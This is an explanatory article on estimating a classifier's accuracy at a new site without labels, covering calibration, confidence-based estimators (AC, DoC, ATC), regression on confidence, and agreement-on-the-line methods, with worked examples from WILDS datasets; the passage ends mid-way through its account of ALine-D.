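# Estimating a model's accuracy at a single site without labels

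## What is being estimated, and why does each site need its own figure?

Label-free accuracy estimation is a family of methods for estimating how often a classifier is right on new data that nobody has labelled. A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as tumour or no tumour for a piece of tissue, or a species for a photograph of an animal. Developers measure its accuracy on data similar to its training data, but other people then use it at sites where the patients, equipment or landscape differ. Its accuracy there is often lower, sometimes by a couple of percentage points and sometimes by more than twenty.

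A hospital that has just received a classifier for chest X-rays has to decide whether to use it. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) starts from nearly the same case. The hospital can run the model on any scan. It also has the developer's validation results, which are the model's outputs on scans kept out of training, with the correct answer for each. It has thousands of recent scans of its own, but to get correct answers for those, radiologists would have to read them one by one.

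Labels of this kind are scarce even in research. According to *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), the full Camelyon17 collection has 1,000 slides of lymph-node tissue from Dutch hospitals, but pathologists have outlined the tumours on only 50 of them. Most work on the problem therefore assumes that, like the hospital, it has no labels from the new site. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) estimates accuracy using a model, labelled validation data from the developer and unlabelled data from the new site. It uses labels from the new site only to check the estimates afterwards.

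### Accuracy and the error of an estimate

The source data are the labelled data the developer used to train and validate the model. A site is one place where the model is used, such as a hospital, a camera location or a region, and has its own data. Researchers study how a model performs beyond the source data by using a shifted test set, which comes from a different distribution. A pooled test set is a shifted test set that mixes data from several sites and yields one accuracy figure.

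Accuracy is the share of cases on which the predicted class matches the label. For n cases with inputs xᵢ, labels yᵢ and predictions f(xᵢ),

accuracy = (1/n) · Σ 1[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ],

where the bracket counts one for a match and zero otherwise. The hospital knows every f(xᵢ) and none of the yᵢ, so it cannot compute the sum. A label-free estimate is a substitute for it that uses labels from the source only.

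The signed error of an estimate is the estimated accuracy minus the true accuracy, in percentage points. If a method estimates the X-ray model's accuracy at 90% and the true accuracy is 82%, the signed error is +8. A positive error can lead the hospital to adopt a model that is too weak, and a negative error can lead it to reject one that is good enough.

Papers mostly report the mean absolute error (MAE), which is the average size of the errors, ignoring their signs. The average is taken over either models or test sets, so an individual error can be very large even when the MAE is small. For example, 49 errors of 1 point and one error of 51 points give an MAE of 2 points.

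### Confidence and calibration

Many label-free estimates start from the model's output. For each input, a neural network computes one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is the model's confidence.

Whether confidence means anything depends on calibration, the match between confidence and the share of predictions that are correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every level p,

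P(prediction correct | confidence = p) = p.

If that condition held for the hospital's scans, the average confidence would equal the accuracy, and the problem would be solved. Modern networks usually fail it even on data like their training data. Guo and colleagues sorted predictions into fifteen bins by confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of cases. For a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the average gap was 16.5 percentage points, and the network was overconfident.

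Their remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax. The developer picks the T that makes the probabilities best fit the labelled validation data. Suppose a two-class model gives scores of 2 and 0. Its confidence is 0.88, and with T = 2 it drops to 0.73. The division doesn't change which score is larger, so the predictions and the accuracy stay the same. On the CIFAR-100 network, temperature scaling cut the average gap to 1.3 points.

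The developer fits T on source data, but Guo and colleagues assume that the validation data and the test data share a distribution, which may not hold at the hospital. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), every model compared had higher calibration error under distribution shift, even after temperature scaling. A model that is well calibrated on the developer's data may therefore be poorly calibrated on the hospital's.

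### How one hospital's data can differ from another's

Writers on the subject sort the differences by which part of the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but p(y | x), the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe this for chest X-rays, where the mix of findings on the scans changes but the chance of pneumonia given a particular set of findings does not. A hospital with older patients might see more scans of a type the model often misclassifies, which would lower the model's accuracy there.

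In label shift, the reverse case, the classes change in frequency but the distribution of inputs within each class, p(x | y), stays the same. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia model trained in August on data in which 0.1% of patients have the disease. During one week in January, the model flags 5% of patients. An outbreak has made pneumonia more common, but a lung with pneumonia looks the same on a scan as it did in August.

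Accuracy can change a lot under label shift. Suppose a model correctly classifies 70% of pneumonia cases and 95% of healthy patients. Its accuracy is 95% where one patient in a thousand has pneumonia, but 87.5% on a ward where 30% of patients have it, even though its accuracy on each class is the same.

The remaining possibility is that the relation between input and label changes, which *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls concept shift. For example, radiologists at the developer's hospital might label a faint shadow as pneumonia, while those at the new hospital wait for a clearer sign. Identical scans would then have different labels at the two hospitals.

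Label shift needs to be distinguished carefully from a change in how radiologists label, because both change what a given input implies. Lipton and colleagues point out that a cough is normally weak evidence of pneumonia but becomes much stronger evidence in an epidemic. Under label shift, this change follows entirely from the new class frequencies, whereas the effect of a change in labeling practice does not.

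Hospitals differ in several ways. For tissue slides, Koh and colleagues list the age and health of the patients, the mix of cancer subtypes, the chemical staining of the tissue and the equipment that captures the image. They note that even within one hospital, the choice of scanner or technician can affect a model significantly.

### Who is in the test set

Much of the evidence on label-free estimates comes from WILDS, a collection of ten datasets that Koh and colleagues built to reproduce shifts seen in real use. The three most relevant datasets here differ in whose data make up the shifted test set.

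| Dataset | Task | Source training data | Shifted test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Tumour or no tumour in a small patch of a tissue slide | 302,436 patches from 3 hospitals | 85,054 patches from 1 other hospital |
| iWildCam | Which of 182 classes (animal species, or "empty") a photo shows | 129,809 photos from 243 cameras | 42,791 photos from 48 other cameras |
| FMoW | Which of 62 kinds of building or land use a satellite image shows | 76,863 images from 2002–2013, 5 world regions | 22,108 images from 2016–2018, the same 5 regions |

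Camelyon17 is the only one of the three whose test set is a single site. It has ten annotated slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. Three hospitals supply the training data, the fourth is used to choose settings, and the fifth is the test set. Koh and colleagues picked the fifth because its patches looked the most different from the rest, so it is a deliberately hard case rather than a typical hospital. They also took equal numbers of tumour and normal patches from every hospital, so the dataset has no label shift, which can't be assumed at a real hospital.

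Koh and colleagues' baseline models averaged 93.2% accuracy on held-back patches from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth. The fourth hospital's figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers stopped training when accuracy there was highest. A buyer at the fifth hospital who relied on that figure would have overestimated the models' average accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points. Koh and colleagues warn that a test at one outside hospital may not be enough. Accuracy also varied from model to model. Across ten training runs that differed only in their random seed, the standard deviation at the fifth hospital was 6.4 points.

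The iWildCam test set pools photos from different camera traps. Koh and colleagues divided 323 cameras at random, so the test cameras are in new places but not unusual ones. Cameras differ in background, lighting, angle, resident animals and number of photos. Across the whole dataset, a camera has between 1 and 8,494 photos, with a median of 194, so the busiest camera counts over forty times as much as a typical one in any accuracy computed over all photos.

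Pooled accuracy also depends on which cameras are in the pool. The same models scored 71.6% on the 48 test cameras and 62.7% on a separate random group of 32, and neither figure is the accuracy at any particular camera. Koh and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the share of photos with no animal in them, which varies from camera to camera. For this dataset they prefer a score that gives rare species equal weight, since accuracy mostly reflects the common classes.

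FMoW (Functional Map of the World) pools images from Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. Its main shift is in time, with training images up to 2013 and test images from 2016 on, and all five regions appear in both periods. Accuracy on the later images averaged 53.0%, but it was 32.3% in Africa and between 55% and 59% in the other four regions.

An older accuracy figure for Africa alone would not have predicted the fall. On held-out images from the training years, the same models reached 69.1% there, well above their accuracy in Asia, Europe and the Americas. Koh and colleagues suggest that label shift caused part of the fall, since African images show far more single homes and far fewer recreational facilities than images from elsewhere. They also suspect that Africa's buildings and land use changed more over the period.

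### Three claims that sound alike

Published evidence that a label-free method works may come from many models on one test set, one model on many test sets, or one model at one site.

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) estimates the accuracy of many trained networks on each shifted test set and reports one MAE across the networks for each set. It uses at least 150 networks for most of the test sets and 50 for one. A low MAE is useful to someone who has many models to choose from.

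Yu and colleagues make a larger comparison, with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Their main score is a rank correlation, which measures whether the estimates put the models in the right order. A method that overstated every model's accuracy by 20 points would get a perfect score. Rank correlation is therefore a reasonable score when the goal is to choose the best model, but it doesn't help in deciding whether that model is good enough.

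Garg and colleagues instead hold the model fixed (for instance DenseNet121, a standard image network) and vary the test set. Many of their test sets are copies of familiar photographs, artificially corrupted with blur or noise. The resulting MAE measures the method's average error over a range of conditions. Guillory and colleagues also average over network architectures when they compare methods.

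The hospital has one model and one stream of scans, so its decision depends on a single signed error. An average error over models or test sets can be small while that error is large, because of how errors cancel and how pools are weighted. Camelyon17 comes closest to the hospital's position because its test data come from one hospital, but the error that Baek and colleagues report for it is a mean over all their models. They observe that models with the same source accuracy differ widely in accuracy on this test set, so this mean is a poor guide to the one model a hospital has been sent. Their iWildCam figure is further from the hospital's position, because it pools 48 cameras as well as averaging over models, and gives no error for any single camera.

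## How do estimates from a model's confidence work?

The simplest label-free estimates need little more than the model's confidence on each scan, which the hospital can record without extra work. Three are in common use: average confidence (AC), difference of confidences (DoC) and average thresholded confidence (ATC). They differ mainly in what they use from the labelled source data. AC uses nothing, DoC uses the model's average overconfidence, and ATC uses a confidence cut-off.

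Ten cases from each place are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose a two-class model produces these confidences:

| Data | Confidences | Mean | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | .99 .97 .95 .92 .90 .85 .80 .70 .62 .55 | 82.5% | 8 of 10 |
| Site | .96 .93 .88 .81 .74 .68 .63 .60 .57 .52 | 73.2% | unknown |

### Average confidence

AC is the mean confidence on the site's cases, read directly as accuracy:

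AC = (1/n) · Σ cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the confidence on case i. Guillory and colleagues derive it from calibration. With a perfectly calibrated model, each case adds its own confidence to the number of correct predictions to expect. The ten site cases add up to 7.32, so AC is 73.2%.

Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025) prove in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring* that, under certain assumptions, AC is unbiased (right on average over repeated samples) and consistent (closer to the truth as the sample grows). In their experiments with two-class models on artificial data, AC often beat more complicated estimators under covariate shift, but the ranking of the estimators depended heavily on the case.

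AC can be right without full calibration, because it only needs mean confidence to equal accuracy, but that match can fail at a site with a different mix of cases. Suppose half the source cases have confidence 0.9 and the model is right on 80% of them, while the other half have confidence 0.6 and the model is right on 70%. Mean confidence and accuracy are both 75%. At a site where four in five cases belong to the high-confidence group, mean confidence is 84% and accuracy is 78%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. Temperature scaling can produce this kind of match. Guo and colleagues choose the temperature that best fits the validation labels, but *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that chooses it to make mean confidence equal source accuracy.

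Full calibration on the source doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate either. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) notes that calibration on the source often fails to carry over even under covariate shift. Suppose a model always has confidence 0.8 on two kinds of scan, but is right on 90% of one kind and 70% of the other. If the source has equal numbers of each, the model is perfectly calibrated there. At a hospital where four in five scans are of the harder kind, the model's accuracy is 74%, but AC is still 80%.

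AC usually overestimates accuracy. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) use geometry to explain why. They show that the error rate implied by AC, the mean of 1 − cᵢ, equals the distance between the model's probabilities and its own predicted classes, so it doesn't depend on the true labels. They also prove that the true error rate can't be lower than the mismatch between the predicted and true class frequencies. If a model labels 40% of patches as tumour when only 20% are, it must be wrong on at least 20% of them, but with a mean confidence of 0.95, AC would estimate the error at 5%.

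On their radar data, AC's error grew with this mismatch. The result shows one situation in which AC has to be too high. AC won't be an overestimate everywhere, since an underconfident model would push it down.

In a two-class task, AC also can't fall below 50%, because the predicted class always has a probability of at least one half. AC therefore can't detect when a model's accuracy at a site is below 50%.

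### Difference of confidences

The developer has labels for the source, so the developer can measure how overconfident the model is there. DoC subtracts that amount from the mean confidence at the site:

DoC = mean site confidence − (mean source confidence − source accuracy).

In the example, the model is overconfident by 82.5 − 80 = 2.5 points on the source, so the DoC estimate is 73.2 − 2.5 = 70.7%.

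Rearranging the terms gives the form that Roschewitz (2023) describes in *Distance Matters For Improving Performance Estimation Under Covariate Shift*, in which the change in mean confidence stands in for the change in accuracy:

DoC = source accuracy − (mean source confidence − mean site confidence).

Mean confidence falls by 9.3 points between source and site, and 80 − 9.3 is again 70.7.

The signed error of DoC is the model's overconfidence at the site minus its overconfidence on the source, so DoC is right only if the two are equal. If the model were overconfident by 12.5 points at the site, its accuracy would be 60.7% and DoC would be 10 points too high. Calibration tends to get worse under shift, so there is no general reason to expect overconfidence to stay constant.

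Temperature scaling makes DoC nearly redundant. Once the developer has lowered mean source confidence to match source accuracy, DoC has no overconfidence left to subtract, so it gives the same estimate as AC. Garg and colleagues found that the two methods had similar errors after temperature scaling in most of their comparisons.

Garg and colleagues confuse accuracy with error in their formulas for both methods. They define AC's estimate of the *error* as the mean confidence, which would be 73.2% in the example. For DoC, they add site confidence to the source error and subtract source confidence. That gives an error of 20 + 73.2 − 82.5 = 10.7%, so a fall in confidence would lower the estimated error. The correct estimate is 20 + 82.5 − 73.2 = 29.3%. The mistake seems to be only in the text, because the printed formulas would produce far larger errors than the paper reports.

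If some classes don't occur at the site, Guillory and colleagues compare only the classes that source and site share. They choose source cases from those classes and take the largest probability among them. In their tests they know which classes are shared, but the operator of a new camera trap may have only a rough idea of which species live nearby.

### Average thresholded confidence

ATC replaces the mean with a count. Garg and colleagues, who proposed it, first give each case a score s that is higher when the model is more certain. They then work in two steps:

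1. On the source, choose the threshold t so that the share of cases with s < t equals the source error.
2. At the site, take the share of cases with s ≥ t as the estimated accuracy.

In the example, the score is the confidence itself. The source error is 20%, so two of the ten source cases must fall below t. The two lowest scores are .55 and .62 and the next is .70, so t can be .65. Six of the ten site cases are above .65, so the ATC estimate of accuracy at the site is 60%.

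The three methods thus give 73.2%, 70.7% and 60% from the same twenty numbers. Nothing in those numbers shows which is closest.

With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the choice of t. Any value between .62 and .70 satisfies the first step, but t = .625 gives an estimate of 70% and t = .69 gives 50%. In *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) choose t from the scores in the validation data, which here gives t = .70 and an estimate of 50%. In a validation set of thousands, the gaps between neighbouring scores are tiny, but the threshold still depends on which cases the set contains. Maaz and colleagues tested a model that sorts tweets into six emotions, redrawing the validation data 1,000 times while keeping the model and test data fixed. The error of the estimate ranged from 0.3 to 2.9 points across the middle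 95% of the draws.

Garg and colleagues try two scores, maximum confidence (as above) and negative entropy. Negative entropy is Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, where pⱼ is the probability of class j. It is zero when all the probability is on one class and lowest when the probability is spread evenly. Unlike maximum confidence, it depends on how the model divides the remaining probability. Maaz and colleagues use the outputs (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.5, 0.5, 0) to show that scores can disagree. Both have a maximum confidence of 0.5, but the second has a higher negative entropy (−0.69 compared with −1.03).

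ATC's main advantage over AC and DoC is that it depends only on how the confidences rank the outputs, not on their absolute size. Maaz and colleagues prove that two scores which put all outputs in the same order always give the same ATC estimate. Squaring every confidence in the example would lower AC sharply, but ATC's threshold would move from .65 to .65² and the same six site cases would lie above it.

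In a two-class task, maximum confidence and negative entropy rank the cases identically, so they give the same estimate. With more classes, the choice between them can matter. Maaz and colleagues found differences of around a tenth of a point on text data and recommend maximum confidence because it is the quickest to compute. In Garg and colleagues' image tests, the average errors of the two scores differed by nearly four points on some datasets, and neither score was always better.

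Temperature scaling has no effect on ATC in a two-class task, because it changes every confidence but not their order. With three or more classes, it can reorder cases. Suppose the raw scores for one case are 1, 0 and −10, and for another 1.8, 0 and 0. Their confidences are 0.73 and 0.75. At a temperature of 2 they become 0.62 and 0.55, so the order reverses. The second case loses more confidence because probability shifts to two other classes, whereas in the first it shifts mostly to one. Reordering can change the threshold and the estimate. Garg and colleagues generally got lower errors from ATC after temperature scaling, though not on every dataset.

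AC needs no number from the source, but its temperature-scaled version needs a temperature, DoC needs an amount of overconfidence, and ATC needs a threshold. Li and colleagues point out that all three numbers are chosen to reproduce the accuracy on the validation data. Li and colleagues also fit a separate value for each predicted class.

### When ATC is right

It is tempting to read the threshold as a test of each prediction, with correct predictions above it and wrong ones below. ATC doesn't need anything so strong. The accuracy is the share of correct predictions above t plus the share of correct ones below it. The estimate is the share of correct predictions above t plus the share of *wrong* ones above it. Subtracting one from the other leaves

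signed error of ATC = share wrong above t − share correct below t.

So ATC's estimate is correct when there are as many wrong predictions above the threshold as correct ones below it. The choice of t guarantees this on the source data. If the two mistakes among the ten source cases have confidences .85 and .62, one wrong prediction (.85) is above the threshold of .65 and one correct prediction (.55) is below it, so the estimate of 80% equals the true accuracy.

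At the site, the number of wrong predictions above the threshold may not match the number of correct predictions below it. Suppose three of the six predictions above .65 are wrong. If three of the four below it are correct, the accuracy is 60% and so is the estimate. If only one of the four is correct, the accuracy is 40%, but ATC still estimates 60% because the confidences are the same, so it is 20 points too high.

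Garg and colleagues state the condition in these terms and expect ATC to work when the shift preserves the balance. The condition is exact, but a hospital without labels can't check it, because telling the two groups apart requires knowing which predictions are correct.

### A small model of success and failure

To show a shift that does preserve the balance, Garg and colleagues analyse an artificial two-class problem with two features. The invariant feature always has the same sign as the label, which is +1 or −1, and its size is spread evenly between two limits. The spurious feature is either +1 or −1. It usually matches the label on the source, but at a site it may match more often, less often or never. In tissue slides, cell shape might be an invariant feature, and stain tint might be a spurious one if the training hospitals happened to stain most of their tumour slides darker.

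The classifier adds the two features with weights,

z = w₁ · (invariant feature) + w₂ · (spurious feature),

and predicts the sign of z. Its confidence rises with the size of z. A classifier with w₂ = 0 would make no mistakes, but one trained on limited data typically gives the spurious feature some weight.

Suppose w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.5, the invariant feature ranges in size from 0.2 to 1.2, and the spurious feature matches the label in 90% of source cases. Where the features agree, z has the right sign and a size of at least 0.7, so the model is always correct. Where they conflict, the spurious feature shifts z by 0.5 in the wrong direction, so the model is wrong whenever the size of the invariant feature is less than 0.5. This happens in 30% of the conflicting cases, or 3% of all source cases.

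ATC must now find a threshold on the size of z with 3% of source cases below it. These cases all come from the conflicting group, because z is never small when the features agree. In a conflicting case, the size of z is the distance of the invariant feature from 0.5. A threshold of 0.15 therefore selects cases with invariant features between 0.35 and 0.65, which are 30% of the conflicting cases and so 3% of all source cases. Half of the selected cases are correct predictions, with invariant features from 0.5 to 0.65. They balance an equal number of mistakes above the threshold, with invariant features from 0.2 to 0.35.

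If the features conflict in 60% of cases at a site instead of 10%, the error rises to 60% × 30% = 18%. The share of cases below the threshold also rises to 18%, so ATC gives the correct accuracy of 82%. The estimate is still correct because only the proportions of agreeing and conflicting cases have changed, not the distribution within each group. Garg and colleagues prove that ATC's estimate is correct in this problem for any classifier with a positive weight on the invariant feature and for any degree of spurious correlation at the site.

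AC and DoC both fail at this site. With the weights above, AC gives an accuracy estimate of 65% and DoC gives 87%. Multiplying both weights by ten raises the confidences without changing any prediction or the order of the cases. The AC estimate then rises to 92% and the DoC estimate to 90%, while the ATC estimate stays at 82%.

The proof assumes enough source data to place the threshold accurately. Only conflicting cases, where the spurious feature doesn't match the label, help to place it, and the source has few of these if the feature almost always matches the label there. With 10,000 source cases of which a tenth conflict, Garg and colleagues' bound on the error in estimated accuracy is about 7 percentage points, at 95% probability.

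ATC breaks down when the invariant feature itself changes. Garg and colleagues show that it overestimates accuracy if the upper limit shrinks at the site, as it might at a hospital where every tumour is at an early stage and looks less distinct. Continuing the numbers above:

| Data | Cases where features conflict | Size of invariant feature | True accuracy | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 10% | 0.2 to 1.2 | 97% | 97% |
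| Site A | 60% | 0.2 to 1.2 | 82% | 82% |
| Site B | 60% | 0.2 to 0.7 | 64% | 64% |
| Site C | 60% | 0.2 to 0.5 | 40% | 70% |

At Site B, a moderate narrowing does no harm. It removes only conflicting cases that were correct and above the threshold, so the two groups that must balance, correct predictions below the threshold and mistakes above it, grow in the same proportion. Once the upper limit drops below 0.65, the correct predictions below the threshold start to disappear while the mistakes above it remain. At Site C, every conflicting case is a mistake and half of them are above the threshold, so 30% of all cases are mistakes that ATC counts as correct.

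### Learning the correction from other shifted sets

DoC assumes that accuracy falls by one point for each point of confidence. A developer who has labelled shifted test sets can check that rate and replace it with a better one. The main method that Guillory and colleagues propose does this by regression. For each labelled set they compute the fall in mean confidence and the fall in accuracy, both relative to the source, and fit a straight line for the model in question:

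fall in accuracy ≈ a + b · (fall in mean confidence).

The accuracy estimate for a new site is the source accuracy minus the fall in accuracy that the line predicts from the fall in confidence. Plain DoC is the special case where the line has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. If the line for the example model had a = 0 and b = 1.5, the 9.3-point fall in confidence would imply a fall of about 14 points in accuracy, and the estimate would be 66% instead of 70.7%.

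The labelled sets can be made from the source data instead of collected at other sites. Guillory and colleagues make most of theirs by applying noise, fog, low contrast and similar effects to photographs from ImageNet, a large collection in 1,000 classes. The original labels still apply to the corrupted copies, so the method needs only the source's labels.

The same regression can use other measures of how far a site is from the source. Guillory and colleagues try several, including the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of the network's internal features, and how well a second classifier can tell source images from new ones. When they fitted the line on some corruptions and tested it on others, most of these measures worked well. The Fréchet distance had an average error of 4 points, the same as the regression on the fall in confidence. On natural shifts, such as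 newly collected photographs, video frames and sketches, its error rose to 11 points, which was worse than AC with no fitting, while the regression on confidence had an error of 5 points.

So a line fitted to one kind of shift can work for another, but other tests went less well. A line fitted on the natural shifts gave worse estimates than plain DoC on two groups of corruptions, with errors of 7 and 10 points compared with 6 and 4. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a classifier had got them wrong, the line fitted on corruptions was off by 39 points on average.

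How well the regression works also depends on how the model was trained. It barely improved the estimates for networks trained on artificially altered images, and for one of them it did worse than AC. Guillory and colleagues suspect that corruptions affect such networks differently, so that a line fitted on corrupted images doesn't fit their results on natural images.

Garg and colleagues test the regression on a shift closer to what a new hospital might bring. Each class in their datasets combines several narrower categories, and the test images come from categories absent in training. For example, a model might learn "dog" from some breeds and be tested on others. They fit the line on corrupted and newly collected images of the familiar categories, but the new categories followed a different line. On one dataset of living things, the regression cut the estimate's error on new categories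 from 24 to 14 points, while ATC had an error of 10 points without any fitting.

The slope b may not transfer because it depends on how a model's confidence responds to particular kinds of change. Blur removes detail, so it tends to lower confidence and accuracy together. But the model may confidently classify an unfamiliar type of tumour as normal tissue, and then accuracy falls while confidence barely changes. Suppose that on blurred images accuracy falls by 15 points for every 10-point fall in confidence. If the new tumours lower accuracy by 15 points and confidence by only 2, a line fitted on blurred images predicts a 3-point fall in accuracy, so the estimate is 12 points too high.

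Labelled data from other hospitals would be a better basis for the line than artificial blur, but there are rarely enough hospitals. In Camelyon17, a developer preparing for the fifth hospital would have only one point, from the fourth hospital, and fitting a line takes at least two.

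## How can agreement between models stand in for labels?

The regression on confidence needs labelled data from other shifted sets. Another group of methods avoids that need by running several models on the same unlabelled cases and comparing their predictions. The agreement between two models is the share of cases on which they predict the same class, and their disagreement is the remaining share. The hospital can compute both without labels.

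### Disagreement as an estimate of error

Suppose two networks are each wrong on 20% of scans. They never disagree if they make exactly the same mistakes, and they disagree on 40% of scans if their mistakes never overlap. Disagreement can therefore be anywhere between zero and twice the error rate. In 2020, Preetum Nakkiran and Yamini Bansal reported that disagreement is close to the error rate for networks of the same design trained on separate samples.

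Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found that disagreement was also close to average error for networks trained on identical data with different random seeds. This is more surprising, because one might expect such copies to make the same mistakes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, copies that differed only in their initial weights had an average error of 33.7% and disagreed on 30.7% of cases. For copies that also had separate training data, the figures were 33.6% and 34.8%.

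Nakkiran and Bansal found that disagreement between copies matches error only in total. Many individual cases have more disagreement than error and many have less, and these differences cancel out. This is evidence against one possible explanation for the match, that every case is either so easy that all copies get it right or so hard that they all guess at random, because disagreement would then equal error on each case.

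Jiang and colleagues prove that this balance follows from calibration. They treat many training runs as one ensemble, whose confidence in a class is the share of runs that predict it. Among all the tissue patches that 80% of runs classify as tumour, two runs picked at random disagree on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32%. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these patches are tumours. A random run misses 20% of the tumours and wrongly flags 80% of the normal patches, so its error is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, which is also 32%. The same holds at every confidence level, and so for the whole dataset.

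If only 60% of those patches are tumours at a new hospital, the runs still disagree on 32% of the patches, but the error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 44%.

Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the argument is circular. The guarantee holds only if the ensemble is calibrated on the new data, and checking this requires labels that could be used to measure accuracy directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement is the error the ensemble would have if its own probabilities were right, so it is closely related to AC and has the same weakness. In their tests on an ensemble of 25 networks, calibration got worse as they included cases with more disagreement, and it was even worse on a shifted test set.

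Disagreement sometimes still matches error after a shift. Jiang and colleagues trained networks on one of four styles of image (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the others. When the networks were pre-trained on ImageNet, disagreement stayed close to error except when networks trained on photographs were tested on cartoons or sketches, and when networks trained on sketches were tested on photographs. Jiang and colleagues have no theory of which shifts will preserve calibration.

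Agreement can also rank models well by accuracy when calibration fails. Yu and colleagues found that ensembles were badly calibrated on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and worse still on RxRx1, a set of cell images from different laboratory batches. But agreement ranked the models well on both, with rank correlations of 0.926 and 0.979. Even when the ranking is good, the accuracy estimates can be far off. *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (2026) tested two methods that estimate the accuracy of language models from their answers alone. Both methods' estimates had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the true accuracies, but they were too high for every model, by an average of 14 points for one method and 10 for the other.

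### From an equality to a line

Baek and colleagues drop the requirement that disagreement equal error and assume only that the two change in the same way between source and site.

The artificial problem used earlier to explain ATC shows why this is a weaker requirement. The classifier there gave the spurious feature a weight of 0.5 and was wrong on 3% of source cases and 18% of cases at Site A. A second classifier with a weight of 0.4 would be wrong on 2% and 12%. The two disagree on 1% of source cases and 6% of cases at Site A. Disagreement is lower than either model's error in both places, but all three figures are six times higher at Site A. Multiplying the first classifier's source error of 3% by six therefore gives its correct error at Site A, 18%, without labels from that site. The calculation also works at Site C, where ATC's estimate was 30 points too high. Disagreement there is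 20%, twenty times its source level, and the first classifier's error is also twenty times higher, at 60%.

This works because the first classifier makes every mistake the second makes, so their disagreement rate equals the difference between their error rates. The mistakes of real networks overlap less completely, so whether the relation holds for them is an empirical question.

Baek and colleagues start from a 2021 finding by John Miller and colleagues, who called it accuracy-on-the-line. When many models' accuracies on a shifted test set are plotted against their source accuracies, the points often fall almost exactly on a straight line. That line can be used to estimate a model's shifted accuracy from its source accuracy, but fitting it requires labels from the shifted set.

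The line is straighter after a probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into the matching position on a standard normal curve. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. The transform stretches the scale near 100%, so the step from 84% to 98% is as long as the step from 50% to 84%.

Baek and colleagues made the same plot for agreement, with one point for each pair of models. They report three regularities, which together they call agreement-on-the-line:

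1. Where accuracy lies close to a line (R² of at least 0.95), so does agreement.
2. In those cases, the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept.
3. Where accuracy is scattered (R² of 0.75 or less), so is agreement.

R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, with 1 meaning that every point lies on it. The fits for the three WILDS datasets, and for CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, were as follows:

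| Shifted test set | Accuracy: slope, intercept | R² | Agreement: slope, intercept | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.952, −0.163 | 0.998 | 0.954, −0.121 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768, −0.287 | 0.999 | 0.839, −0.226 | 0.996 |
| iWildCam | 0.700, −0.037 | 0.738 | 0.411, −0.094 | 0.424 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373, 0.046 | 0.263 | 0.381, 0.075 | 0.226 |

The second regularity makes the method possible, since it lets a line drawn without labels replace one that needs them. It doesn't follow from Jiang and colleagues' equality. Baek and colleagues compare networks of different designs and successive versions of one network saved during training, and for most of these pairs agreement does not equal accuracy on either source or shifted data. The regularity also seems specific to neural networks. On a fog-corrupted version of CIFAR-10, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers followed the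 same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement lines had different slopes.

### ALine-S and ALine-D

The simpler of Baek and colleagues' two estimators is ALine-S:

1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source data.
2. For every pair of models, measure agreement on the source and at the site.
3. Apply the probit transform to the agreements and fit a straight line by least squares, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
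4. Put each model's source accuracy through the line:

estimated site accuracy = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b),

where Φ converts the result back into a percentage.

For a satellite-image model with 60% source accuracy, the probit of the accuracy is 0.253. The FMoW agreement line gives 0.954 × 0.253 − 0.121 = 0.121, which converts back to an estimated accuracy of 54.8%. The true accuracy line gives 0.952 × 0.253 − 0.163 = 0.078, or 53.1%, so the estimate is 1.7 points too high for a model exactly on the accuracy line. Most models lie a little above or below that line, and the distance adds to the error or offsets it.

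ALine-S uses the model's behaviour at the site only through the fitted line. If one model copes unusually well there, its estimate hardly changes. ALine-D corrects this by using each model's own agreements. If accuracy and agreement follow the same line, subtracting one from the other removes the intercept, and for any two models

mean site accuracy = site agreement + a · (mean source accuracy − source agreement),

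with every term on the probit scale. The bracket is the gap between accuracy and agreement on the source, which the developer can measure. The formula assumes that the gap at the site is a times as large.

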